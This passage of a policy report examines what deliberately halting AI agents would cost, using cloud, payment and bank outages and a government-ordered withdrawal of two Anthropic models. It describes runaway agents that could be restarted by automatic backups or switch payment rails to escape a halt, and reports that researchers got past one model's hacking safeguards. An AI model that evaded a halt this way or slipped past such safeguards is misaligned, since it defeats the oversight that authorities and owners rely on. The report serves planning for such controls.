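| Days | Contact with on-call surgeons, remote repair of scanners, supplies ordered by phone | Patients awaiting surgery or tests |
| Weeks | Insurance-funded treatment, approval of wages for public work | Poor patients and day labourers |
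| Months | Salaries, online classes, business relationships, bids for contracts | Public employees, students and small firms |

The entry for patient records comes from the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. *When the lights went out* reports that hospitals in Portugal lost access to records, digital prescribing and scans within minutes, and that the emergency number was temporarily unreachable. The loss of power contributed to all of this, so an internet outage alone might have done less damage.

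How quickly an outage harms people depends mainly on how long somebody can cover for the missing service. Nobody can cover for a failed emergency call. Khyber Hospital treated patients on credit for three weeks when the insurance website was unavailable, and a family missing a salary can manage until its savings run out. The poorest people tend to run out of reserves first, so a harm that looks slow on average can arrive within days for a patient who has no savings and whose hospital has no cash.

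This is a reason to treat p, the share of work that cannot wait in the formula for a halt of AI agents, as rising in jumps. Dialysis claims could wait while the hospital gave patients credit, but it stopped doing so on 26 August, and from the next session the claims were urgent.

Open-ended shutdowns expose more people to the harms in the later rows of the table. Access Now counted 75 shutdowns in 33 countries that continued from 2025 into 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) write in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns with no end date are increasing every year. Families and hospitals can't ration their reserves sensibly if they don't know how long a shutdown will last.

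### Which agents' work could wait

Nobody has yet halted enough AI agents to test this timeline on them, so applying it to agents is inference. Kashmir's experience probably overstates the harm of a halt at a model provider, which would leave phones, roads and the rest of the internet working. A patient whose hospital's agent stops could still call the hospital. A halt at a payment rail would be closer to what happened in Tigray, although without the siege.

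The fast path would include agents that sort patients' messages by urgency, monitor heart readings from people at home or help send out ambulances. If one of these agents stopped without a person ready to take over, somebody could be hurt within minutes. There are probably few such agents today, since companies still give agents mostly narrow jobs. But like emergency calls, which made up a tiny part of Optus's traffic, they could account for most of the serious harm.

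Halting agents that handle insurance claims, payroll, benefit applications and stock orders would mostly cause harm gradually. How long they could safely stay off depends on how soon people need their work done. A payroll agent can stop harmlessly for a week after payday but not on the day before. An agent that bids for contracts can stay off until the bid is due, and an authority could prevent much of the harm from missed deadlines by postponing them for as long as the halt lasts. Officials in Kashmir relaxed the seven-day deadline for insurance documents, but this helped little because hospitals still couldn't verify patients offline.

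Ordinary customer-service agents are harder to classify. They seem dispensable, but a customer's complaint finally alerted Optus. If a halt also stops the agents that answer complaints, the operator may not find out what else the halt has broken.

A halted service should also fail visibly. Optus phones didn't switch networks promptly because the towers still seemed to work. The calls that eventually got through may have taken 40 to 60 seconds to connect, mostly in silence. An agent service that accepts a patient's message and leaves it in a queue could do similar damage. A clear error would at least prompt the patient, or the clinic's software, to try something else.

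Operators could prepare for a pause by keeping counts of urgent work alongside their money estimates: how many urgent patient messages their agents handle in an hour, how many treatments await approval, and how many people are due wages this week. For each count, they would also need to know who could do the work by hand and for how long. Optus lacked even a count of urgent work for the regions where calls were failing.

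## Tracing what depends on a cloud provider

An operator that knows how much urgent work its agents do still has to find out which outside services that work depends on. Cloud companies' reports on their own outages are some of the best evidence of these dependencies. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 is especially useful to study because it started with one database service in one region.

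### The AWS failure of October 2025

The region was Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as AWS's most popular. The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October (2:48 am in Virginia) and lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that AWS sells to customers and also uses inside many of its own services. Programs find DynamoDB by name through the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numeric addresses. AWS uses two programs, the Planner and the Enactor, to update these address records automatically. The Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the servers behind each name. Three copies of the Enactor apply the plans independently, so that the others can continue if one fails.

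That night, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up of very old plans, which deleted the one that had just come into force. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses and the automation unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

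They identified the cause by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 am, less than three hours after the fault began, but about 80% of the outage remained.

Most of the delay involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management system holds a temporary lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to check the server every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, so EC2 couldn't start new machines on those servers. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

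New machines could then start, but many couldn't communicate because of a backlog of network settings. As a result, health checks kept failing for machines that were fine, and the load balancers, which spread requests across machines, automatically took them out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

| AWS service | What it was waiting for | Back to normal |
|---|---|---|
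| DynamoDB | Its address record | 2:40 am |
| Connect (call centres) | DynamoDB, then load balancers and Lambda | 1:20 pm |
| EC2 (new virtual machines) | DynamoDB, then leases and network settings | 1:50 pm |
| Load balancers | Network settings for new machines | 2:09 pm |
| Lambda (short programs run on request) | DynamoDB, then load balancers and new machines | 2:15 pm |
| Redshift (data analysis) | DynamoDB, then replacement machines | 4:05 am on 21 October |

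Some of the affected customers had no obvious reason to think they relied on Northern Virginia. Because of a defect, Redshift looked up certain users' permissions through a system there, wherever the customer's data was. For about an hour and a half, those users couldn't run queries in any region. Some customers also had trouble signing in to the AWS control page for other regions. A company that had put everything in Frankfurt to avoid Virginia's outages could have had either problem. Owners of internet-connected mattresses, most of whom probably hadn't thought much about cloud regions, had sleepless nights, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

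CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the losses from the AWS failure at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars. Ordering a three-hour halt of a cloud region could do damage on this scale, because in the AWS failure three hours without one database led to more than fourteen hours of disruption. A shorter fault would probably have been easier to recover from, because leases expired gradually and engineers would have had fewer to renew.

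The failure was also unlike a halt in that virtual machines already running stayed healthy throughout. An AI agent on one of them could have kept working if it didn't need DynamoDB or another failed service.

### Cloudflare and Microsoft

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and delivering pages faster. Its failure on 18 November 2025 was shorter than AWS's but affected the network worldwide. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The software that handles traffic had a limit of 200 entries for this file and crashed when the new version exceeded it. Errors began shortly after 11:20 UTC, most traffic recovered by 14:30, and the last services returned at 17:06.

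Customers who wanted to route their traffic around Cloudflare had to change their settings on its dashboard. But the dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. Turnstile was down too, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't log in to change them.

The largest comparable failure of 2026 was at Microsoft. The *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled this combination, but the defect made servers stop responding.

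Traffic from each failed server then moved to healthy ones and overloaded them. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Whenever servers came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, although Redmond's own email returned after nearly 18 hours.

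This outage also affected AI systems. OpenAI warned in *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) that the tools linking ChatGPT to Microsoft's services weren't working as expected. According to outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026), requests from Anthropic's Claude to read mail, calendars and shared files could also fail. The models could still answer questions, but an assistant asked to reply to a customer's email might not have been able to open it.

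### Where dependencies hide

Cloud services that look separate to customers often share the same control systems, which start machines, assign addresses and check permissions. After an earlier failure in Northern Virginia, AWS (2021) explained that monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and part of EC2's management all ran on one internal network. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* describes how, in July 2024, trouble in one internal unit of a data-streaming service disrupted logging, Lambda, Redshift and several other services for almost seven hours. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a DynamoDB failure that had already spread to other services in the region in 2015. AWS's engineers presumably know these systems better than anyone, yet they haven't removed the problem in ten years.

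Sign-in services are easy to overlook because people use them for only a few seconds. In February 2026, some North American customers had trouble reaching Microsoft 365 because they confirmed their logins through Duo, a Cisco product, according to a notice in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2026). During the Cloudflare outage, most new logins through the company's Access service failed, while people who were already logged in could continue. In a similar outage, a runaway agent might keep its existing session while the engineer trying to stop it couldn't log in.

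Cloud providers depend on suppliers of their own. Missouri S&T's notice *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026) reports that a configuration change at an outside network company disrupted access to Microsoft 365 for 27 minutes in April 2026. In October, a fault in an underground power cable disrupted Google's London region for about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds Bank among the businesses affected. It also describes a six-hour Cloudflare failure in February that was hard to diagnose because customers might not have realised Cloudflare was the source.

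An outage can also disable the tools engineers need to understand and repair it. At AWS, engineers had to restore key internal tools before they could complete the recovery. The Stack (2026) reported that Microsoft's status page also seemed to fail during an outage in January 2026, either because it shared the affected infrastructure or because too many people were checking it. Cloudflare hosts its status page outside its own infrastructure so that the two don't fail together. The page still went down by coincidence during the November outage, which led some of the engineers to suspect an attack.

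Outages can also impair security tools. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system for removing malicious emails after delivery was slower than usual because it couldn't get fresh information about threats. A halt meant to contain dangerous agents could likewise weaken the software that detects them.

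### Mapping dependencies before a halt

*The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (Krebs on Security, 2025) includes advice to divide up applications so that one provider's outage doesn't spread, and to monitor continuously for reliance on a single vendor. To do either, a business first needs a list of what it relies on.

An inventory of dependencies can start by following one task from beginning to end. Makhana Mornings' *Microsoft 365 connector failures expose AI’s shared dependencies* (2026) recommends checking whether a whole task can continue, not just whether the model responds. For the shop's agent that restocks coffee, the inventory would include the rented cloud machine, the model provider, the mailbox for contacting wholesalers, the card network and the wholesaler's ordering page. It should also include whatever the owner uses to log in, receive warnings and switch the agent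 off. A week's record of the agent's network connections would probably reveal a few services that nobody remembered to list.

The owner then asks each supplier about its own dependencies:

- Which cloud regions do you use, and does anything outside a region stop working if that region fails?
- Who provides your sign-in, DNS and network connections?
- If you switch to a backup, where is it, and who else will be using it at the time?
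- Have you ever restarted the service after a complete stop?

A small shop that asks its suppliers which cloud services they depend on may not get answers. Regulators already require some suppliers to the financial system to report these dependencies, but most customers have to rely on contracts, published outage reports and goodwill. Even a cooperative supplier can be wrong about its own dependencies, because defects like the one in Redshift may show up only when something fails.

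Suppose the cloud region that runs the shop's agent might be halted, and the owner gets the following (invented) answers.

| Part of the system | What the owner learns | What happens if the region stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud machine | A backup starts automatically in another region | The agent comes back by itself |
| Model provider | The backup model's provider uses the same region | The agent has no model |
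| Mailbox | It runs elsewhere, but its sign-in service doesn't | Existing logins work and new ones fail |
| Card payments | They run elsewhere | Payments still work |
| Wholesaler | Its ordering page is in the region | The shop has to order by phone |
| Off switch | It is on the cloud company's control page, in the region | The owner may be unable to use it |

The table changes the estimated loss from a halt. Both models would stop together, so having a second model would not make switching as easy as the owner thought. In the loss formula, s, the share of urgent work that nobody can switch elsewhere, would be higher than expected.

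The example also shows that preparing for an outage can conflict with preparing for a halt. The automatic backup helps if a storm takes out the region, but it could also restart a runaway agent that an authority had stopped there. Here, the missing model happens to prevent that. If the owner fixed the model problem by choosing a provider in another region, the agent could resume running despite the halt. Requiring a person to approve the move would solve this, but it would slow recovery from ordinary outages.

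### Switching things off on purpose

Switch-off tests can find dependencies that the questions miss. The owner could start with a copy of the agent that can't spend money, block one service at a time, and check whether the coffee order still goes through. Later tests can briefly block services for the real agent at a quiet time.

The test has to last long enough. A five-minute test might have missed most of AWS's trouble, since many leases would still have been valid. For the shop, the important limits might be how long a login lasts and how long the program stores an address. The test should also run under realistic conditions. Constantin reports that Microsoft tested the defective update on weaker hardware with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe. The Microsoft outage also needed several conditions at once, so it's worth blocking services that share a supplier at the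 same time.

Blocking a service doesn't reproduce every kind of failure, because a broken service may keep running and return wrong answers. When DynamoDB failed, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. The site could also bypass its account-checking system if that system didn't respond, but the system responded with invalid information, so customers couldn't open or update support cases for almost three hours. On older parts of Cloudflare's network, the bot detector stayed up but gave every visitor the score of a bot, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people. The shop could test for this kind of failure by giving its agent an empty stock list and checking that it doesn't order everything in the catalogue.

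The command for stopping agents needs the same test. In Cloudflare's February 2026 outage, a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. A tool for halting particular agents could likewise halt all of them if someone gave it an empty list. Even protective changes can cause outages. Cloudflare caused a 25-minute failure on 5 December 2025 while trying to reduce the risk from a newly found software vulnerability (Cloudflare, 2025).

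Finally, the owner has to check that they can stop and restart the agent without the service that has stopped. The shop needs a second way to cut the agent off, such as freezing its card through the bank. The owner can't do that if the bank's app sends its login code to a mailbox whose sign-in service is in the halted region. The shop also needs to keep a copy of the agent's settings outside the region, along with the phone numbers of the bank and the wholesalers. In a practice run without the cloud company's control page, the owner would freeze the card, find out whether the last order had gone through, order tomorrow's coffee by phone, and then bring the agent back from the saved copy.

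## Pausing payments and markets

Freezing one shop's card stops one agent from spending. An authority facing thousands of runaway agents might not know which cards to freeze, so it might consider pausing a payment system or a market for everyone. Governments and exchanges have done this deliberately several times, usually to stop a panic. Payment systems have also stopped by accident, and those cases best show what happens when nobody has prepared.

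### Two accidental stoppages

At 4:58 am on 8 July 2022, the core network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, failed. More than 12 million customers lost service, and engineers took until 7:00 the next morning to restore it, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers networks for resiliency and reliability* (2024). BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes* attributes the failure to a configuration error during an upgrade, which flooded the core routers with data until they crashed.

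One of those customers was Interac, which runs Canada's domestic debit card network and a popular service for sending money between bank accounts. Many people therefore lost debit payments and some banking functions as well as their phones (The Wire Report's *After Rogers outage, Interac failure highlights need for more risk oversight* (2022)). Interac was fully working again on Saturday morning, after its telecoms provider reconnected it (Vixio's *Canadian Telco Outage Causes Payments System Havoc* (2022)).

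Shoppers used cash, though some cash machines had also failed, or paid by credit card in shops whose connection didn't come from Rogers. A debit purchase needs live approval from the buyer's bank, so the failed purchases weren't queued to settle later. Shoppers paid another way, came back another day or went without.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had the opposite problem on 27 February 2025, when payments piled up in a queue. Its T2 system carries large payments between banks, along with many ordinary wages and pensions. On an average day in 2025 it settled about 431,000 euro payments, worth €1.93 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. A related system, T2S, settles securities trades. T2S began to fail at 8:07 am and T2 at 10:15 am, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails*, a statement from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

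Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that technicians first blamed an error in the database the two systems share. They didn't switch to the backup because they expected it to copy the same error. In the afternoon they found that the real cause was faulty hardware. They finished moving to the backup at 5:15 pm, and settlement resumed at 6 pm.

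The fallback was an emergency channel for critical payments, such as those involving foreign currencies. Banks had to enter each payment by hand, and the channel carried only a few dozen, about one for every 10,000 that T2 settles on a normal day. All other payments waited in a queue. Staff worked into the night to clear it, but some payments went through too late for banks to process on Friday. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late, as did many people in Austria who were due salaries or pensions. One Dutch broker's clients paid interest on loans that had never reached them.

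Friday was also payday for many public employees and pensioners. The economist Alistair Milne told Reuters that if the failure had lasted another day, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that hadn't arrived. A bank that trusts the payer can cover for a stopped payment system for a while, much as Khyber Hospital covered for the unavailable insurance website.

Postponing deadlines limited the damage. T2S moved its main cut-off for settling trades from 4 pm to 10 pm, according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*. Business Day's *ECB’s multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025) reports that Switzerland's stock exchange extended its settlement day. Two weeks later, ESMA (2025) announced that regulators didn't expect anyone to charge penalties for trades that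 had failed to settle on those two days.

The ECB also runs an instant-payment system, TIPS. It was available for 99.99% of 2025, so it must have worked for most of that day. TIPS handles more than six times as many euro payments as T2, but they are worth only €2.2 billion a day, roughly a thousandth of T2's total. Banks top up their TIPS accounts with money from T2, and according to ESMA's statement, the failure blocked transfers between the two systems. TIPS could therefore move only the money that banks had already put there. A second payment system may run short of funds even if it has plenty of computing capacity.

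T2 failed twice more, on 29 June and 6 July 2026, because of a software update. The second failure lasted less than an hour (PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (2026)).

### Closing the banks

In a planned pause, unlike in these failures, somebody can choose what stays open and use the time to fix something. The table gives the basic terms of six well-known planned pauses.

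| Pause | Who ordered it | Length | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, March 1933 | The president | A week for the first banks | Making change, and essential payments for food, medicine and wages |
| Cypriot banks, March 2013 | The government | 12 days | Cash machines, with limits, and most card payments |
| Greek banks, June–July 2015 | The government | Three weeks | Electronic payments within Greece, and €60 a day in cash |
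| New York Stock Exchange, 1914 | Its board, at the Treasury secretary's suggestion | Four and a half months | From 12 August, limited trading at or above the last prices |
| New York Stock Exchange, September 2001 | The exchange, after talks with officials | Four trading days | Banks and payment systems |
| Hong Kong stock exchange, October 1987 | Its governing committee | Four trading days | Banks, but no trading in shares or index futures |

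The 1933 holiday followed a smaller one that went badly. On 14 February, Michigan's governor closed every bank in the state to save one of them, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit. The financial historian William Silber explains in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) that depositors elsewhere took the closure as proof that banks were unsafe. In the four weeks to 8 March, the public's cash holdings rose by $1.78 billion, or about a third. By 4 March, all 48 states had closed their banks or restricted withdrawals.

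President Franklin Roosevelt then closed banks nationwide, which left no open bank for anyone to run to. The closure was due to last four days, but Roosevelt extended it by three. During the closure, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which let the Federal Reserve print new currency and lend it to banks against almost anything they owned. Reopened banks would then be able to pay every depositor who asked. To keep cautious regional Reserve Banks from refusing to lend, Roosevelt also promised them by telegram that he would ask Congress to cover any losses on these loans. In Silber's view, the two measures amounted to a guarantee of all deposits in the banks that reopened.

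Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on Sunday 12 March, and banks that the Treasury considered sound reopened over the following days, starting in the largest financial centres. Depositors queued to put money back, and by the end of March they had returned two-thirds of the extra cash they had withdrawn. But 4,215 banks, holding nearly $4 billion in deposits, were still closed in mid-April.

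Other historians give the holiday less credit. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore attribute the recovery in share prices to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation. Wigmore also argues that the inspections can't have reassured many people, because officials had only a few days and no standards for deciding which banks should reopen. Silber answers that the quality of the inspections hardly mattered with a guarantee in place.

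The returning cash supports Silber, since most of it came back before the policies that Temin and Wigmore emphasise. But some of it may have come back because the Federal Reserve had threatened to publish the names of people hoarding gold. Silber also points to the 15.34% jump in the Dow Jones share index on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure. That evidence is weaker, because the jump is a single price change that reflects all the news since 3 March and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

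Cyprus had already announced a rescue plan when it closed its banks, but the plan frightened depositors. On 16 March 2013, the government and its European lenders agreed to tax every bank deposit, including small deposits that insurance was supposed to protect. Parliament rejected the tax three days later. A second agreement, on 25 March, spared insured deposits, wound down the country's second-largest bank and eventually converted nearly half of the uninsured deposits at the largest bank into shares. The banks reopened on 28 March to orderly queues.

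It is hard to say how much confidence had returned, because customers could withdraw only €300 a day. Some restrictions lasted another two years. The pause had also been incomplete, because the two troubled banks' London operations stayed open and depositors with accounts there could still take their money out.

Greece closed its banks on 29 June 2015, after talks with its lenders broke down and the ECB refused to increase its emergency loans to them. The banks closed without an agreed plan to fix the problem. Many pensioners had no cash card, so the government had to open some branches for them a few days later. Other people switched to cards and online payments, which still worked within the country.

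Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum on 5 July. Eight days later the government accepted broadly similar terms, and the ECB then lent more. The banks reopened on 20 July, but customers could withdraw only €420 a week, equal to the earlier limit of €60 a day. The government lifted the last controls on moving money abroad in September 2019. The closure stopped the withdrawals and kept the banks from failing until there was a deal, but it didn't restore normal banking.

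### Closing the exchanges

At the end of July 1914, as war began in Europe, American officials feared that Europeans would sell their American securities and take the proceeds home in gold. If British investors had sold just 5% of their holdings, the reserves of New York's banks would have halved, according to *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914* (Silber, 2007). On the morning of 31 July, the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, suggested to the New York Stock Exchange that it close. Less than fifteen minutes before trading was due to start, its board voted to do so.

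McAdoo used the time to supply emergency currency. Banks could exchange a wide range of their assets for banknotes, which let them meet withdrawals. He also set up a government bureau to insure cargoes against war risk, so that American cotton and wheat could reach Europe and earn gold. No bank suspended withdrawals. By 11 November the dollar had recovered enough for gold exports to stop. Bond trading resumed on 28 November and share trading on 12 December.

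It is less certain that the exchange needed to close. An earlier paper, Silber (2003), *Birth of the Federal Reserve*, looked for signs of the crash that the closure supposedly prevented. A smaller New York exchange had opened for half an hour on 31 July. Shares in six large companies traded there, of which two rose, two fell and two didn't move. In late August, prices in an informal street market were still close to those of 30 July. Silber concludes that the danger of a crash had passed within a month, and that McAdoo kept the exchange shut to hold gold in the country until the new Federal Reserve Banks could open in November.

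The street prices can't show what would have happened on 31 July, because by late August banks had the emergency currency and Europeans had no easy way to sell. But they are good evidence against keeping the exchange closed for the next three and a half months. Once the exchange was shut, officials found a second, largely unrelated use for the pause.

Silber (2003), *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, examines the street market. Within eleven days of the closure, brokers were gathering on New Street, behind the exchange. The exchange persuaded the leading newspapers not to print street prices and barred its members from helping to settle street trades. It also began matching buyers and sellers through its own clearing house, but only at or above the prices of 30 July, so sellers there could find no buyer for a share worth less than that. Among the 71 shares Silber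 studied, New Street offered better terms than the clearing house about 63% of the time.

Trading on New Street cost more than it had on the exchange before the war, with the gap between buying and selling prices averaging 2.47% instead of 1.34%. Volume was also small. On an average day in the autumn, 8,000 to 12,000 shares changed hands, compared with about 250,000 for the same companies before the closure. The ban stopped at least 95% of the trading, but anyone who badly needed to sell could do so.

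MoneyWeek's *12 December 1914* says prices fell nearly a quarter over the period, which doesn't fit Silber's data. The figure probably comes from the Dow Jones index. Its publisher later changed the list of companies and recalculated the old values, which created an apparent 24% drop. On the list in use at the time, the index rose about 4% between the closure and the reopening.

The 2001 closure had the most straightforward purpose of the six. The attacks of 11 September had wrecked telephone and data lines in lower Manhattan, and many trading firms had lost their offices. Engineers restored the lines, firms tested their connections on the Saturday, and the exchange opened on Monday 17 September. The Federal Reserve had meanwhile lent heavily to individual banks. According to research that Silber cites in the 2007 paper, this lending was the key to limiting the financial damage. The Dow fell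 7.1% on the first day, but the exchange handled record volume without trouble. Within two months the index had returned to its pre-attack level.

People who oppose pausing markets at all usually cite Hong Kong's closure in 1987. On Monday 19 October, its main share index fell 11%, and New York's Dow then fell 22.6%. The next morning, the Hong Kong exchange announced that it would close for the rest of the week, citing panic and a backlog of unsettled trades. The futures market had a worse problem, because many investors there had bet on the index rising. If they couldn't pay their losses, a guarantee company with only HK$15 million of capital was supposed to pay instead. Over the weekend, the government, banks and brokers put together a HK$2 billion rescue for the company. When trading resumed on 26 October, the index fell 33% in a day.

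New York had stayed open, and the Dow rose almost 6% the day after its crash. Investors in Hong Kong who needed cash had to wait a week and could do nothing about their losses in the meantime. The closure also hurt the futures market, where brokers normally collect money from losing investors every day and can close the positions of those who don't pay. After a week's closure, those daily payments had built up into one enormous bill.

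But the closure probably didn't cause most of the fall. Over all of October, Hong Kong's market lost about 46%, while Australia's, which stayed open, lost about 42%. The better objection is that closing made a similar loss more dangerous by concentrating it in one morning and preventing people who wanted to sell earlier from doing so.

### Does a named repair make the difference?

One explanation for this mixed record is that a pause works when it allows time for a specific repair. The US cases of 1933 and 2001 and the first weeks of the 1914 closure fit this explanation well. Michigan's bank holiday had no agreed rescue behind it and made matters worse. Greece had nothing to announce for the first two weeks, and its restrictions long outlasted the closure.

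Cyprus and Hong Kong are harder to fit into this pattern because both used the pause to repair something. In Cyprus, the first proposal threatened the people it needed to reassure. Hong Kong's rescue saved the guarantee company but gave nobody a reason to hold shares. A repair has to address whatever was making people leave, and they have to know about it before banks or markets reopen.

A pause also has to cover the places people would otherwise go. Michigan's bank closure sent depositors rushing to banks elsewhere, while Roosevelt's covered every state. In 1914, the regional American exchanges closed along with New York's, and the main European ones had already shut.

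Seven famous cases can't prove any of this, especially since a good repair might have worked without a pause. McAdoo nearly tested this in June 1913, when Wall Street was nervous about the government's tariff cuts. According to Silber's 2007 paper, he offered banks the same kind of emergency currency while everything stayed open. No bank asked for any, yet railway shares rose more than 2.5% the next day, their largest gain in the first half of the year. Tariff worries are much milder than a bank run, but an authority that already has a repair ready should at least consider announcing it without closing anything.

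### When the payers are agents

A bank run is partly caused by what people believe, so a credible promise can stop it. Reassurance won't fix a purchasing agent that has started ordering thousands of unwanted items because of a bad software update. If nothing else has changed, the agent will resume ordering when the payment network reopens. The repair would have to be technical, such as correcting the update or cancelling the affected agents' permission to pay, and whoever orders the pause would first need a realistic idea of how long that would take.

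Deadlines are a second difference. In February 2025, a six-hour extension rescued many trades, and regulators could deal with the penalties two weeks later. Suppose a wholesaler offers a shop's agent a price for coffee that is good for 60 seconds. If payments pause for ten minutes, the offer expires. The wholesaler's agent sells the coffee to someone else, the shop's agent starts looking again, and a third agent cancels the van. No official could find and extend thousands of such deadlines in time.

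The programs would have to handle this themselves. During a halt, a payment network could answer every request with a standard notice that payments are paused and a time to try again. Agents' contracts could suspend their deadlines when that notice arrives, but only if both sides had agreed to this beforehand. A long halt would still spoil some deals, since the wholesaler can't hold the coffee indefinitely.

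The notice would also help with retries. Suppose 100,000 agents each have one payment to make and retry every five seconds. The network would receive 20,000 requests a second, or 72 million in an hour. If each agent instead waited one second, then two, then four, doubling the wait each time, it would retry only 11 times in the hour, for a total of 1.1 million requests. The agents should also vary their waits at random, or they will all retry at the same instant. Without these measures, the waiting requests could overwhelm the network as it reopened, as happened to Microsoft's mail servers.

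Agents that switch to another payment system would be harder to deal with. The brokers on New Street needed eleven days to build a noticeable market because they had to find one another and agree on how to settle. An agent whose owner has listed a bank transfer as a fallback could switch in under a second. Pausing only the card network might then push the trouble somewhere else, as Michigan's governor did. It could also make things worse, because a bank transfer is usually harder to reverse than a card payment. If the card payment was still waiting in a queue, the shop could pay twice.

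Well-behaved agents could cause problems on the second rail too. If it has as little money available as TIPS had in 2025, a rush of legitimate payments could use that money up. Trying another bank may not help either. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reports that the October 2026 outage caused problems for customers of several British banks at once. An agent that tried one bank after another would have added to the load on each.

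An owner can remove part of this risk by giving the agent separate rules for a fault and a halt. The agent may try a bank transfer if the card network doesn't respond, but it waits for a person if the network returns a notice that an authority has paused payments. These rules take little effort to add and keep the fallback for ordinary outages. They won't restrain an agent whose own software has gone wrong, so the authority would still need banks to refuse that agent's transfers. At present a bank often can't tell whether a person or a program sent a payment.

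Pausing every electronic payment system at once would avoid that problem but do much more harm. Greece restricted cash and kept electronic payments running. A halt aimed at agents would do the reverse, since agents can only pay electronically, and people would have to use cash or cards that work offline. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports on a survey in which 92% of 25 central banks said that offline ways to pay were limited or unavailable. In those countries, a full payments halt lasting even a day would leave many people unable to buy food.

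## Halting a model provider

A halt at a model provider would leave payments running, so people could still buy food. A government has already caused this kind of halt. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all their users, one of them for more than 18 days.

The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same system with different safeguards. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic made Fable generally available on 9 June with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

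### From release to withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

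At 1 pm Eastern time the next day, a Friday, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They were still running when the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm (time from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

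Anthropic also had to stop other companies from supplying the models. At 9:26 pm, Amazon's cloud business announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (notice reproduced in Pingoru, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). Fable's users had lost access by about 10 pm.

Officials maintained that Amazon's method unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said this kind of order didn't require review by other departments, and none took place. People close to the administration also blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem when it could have paused access itself.

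Anthropic objected that the method was little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to such tricks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

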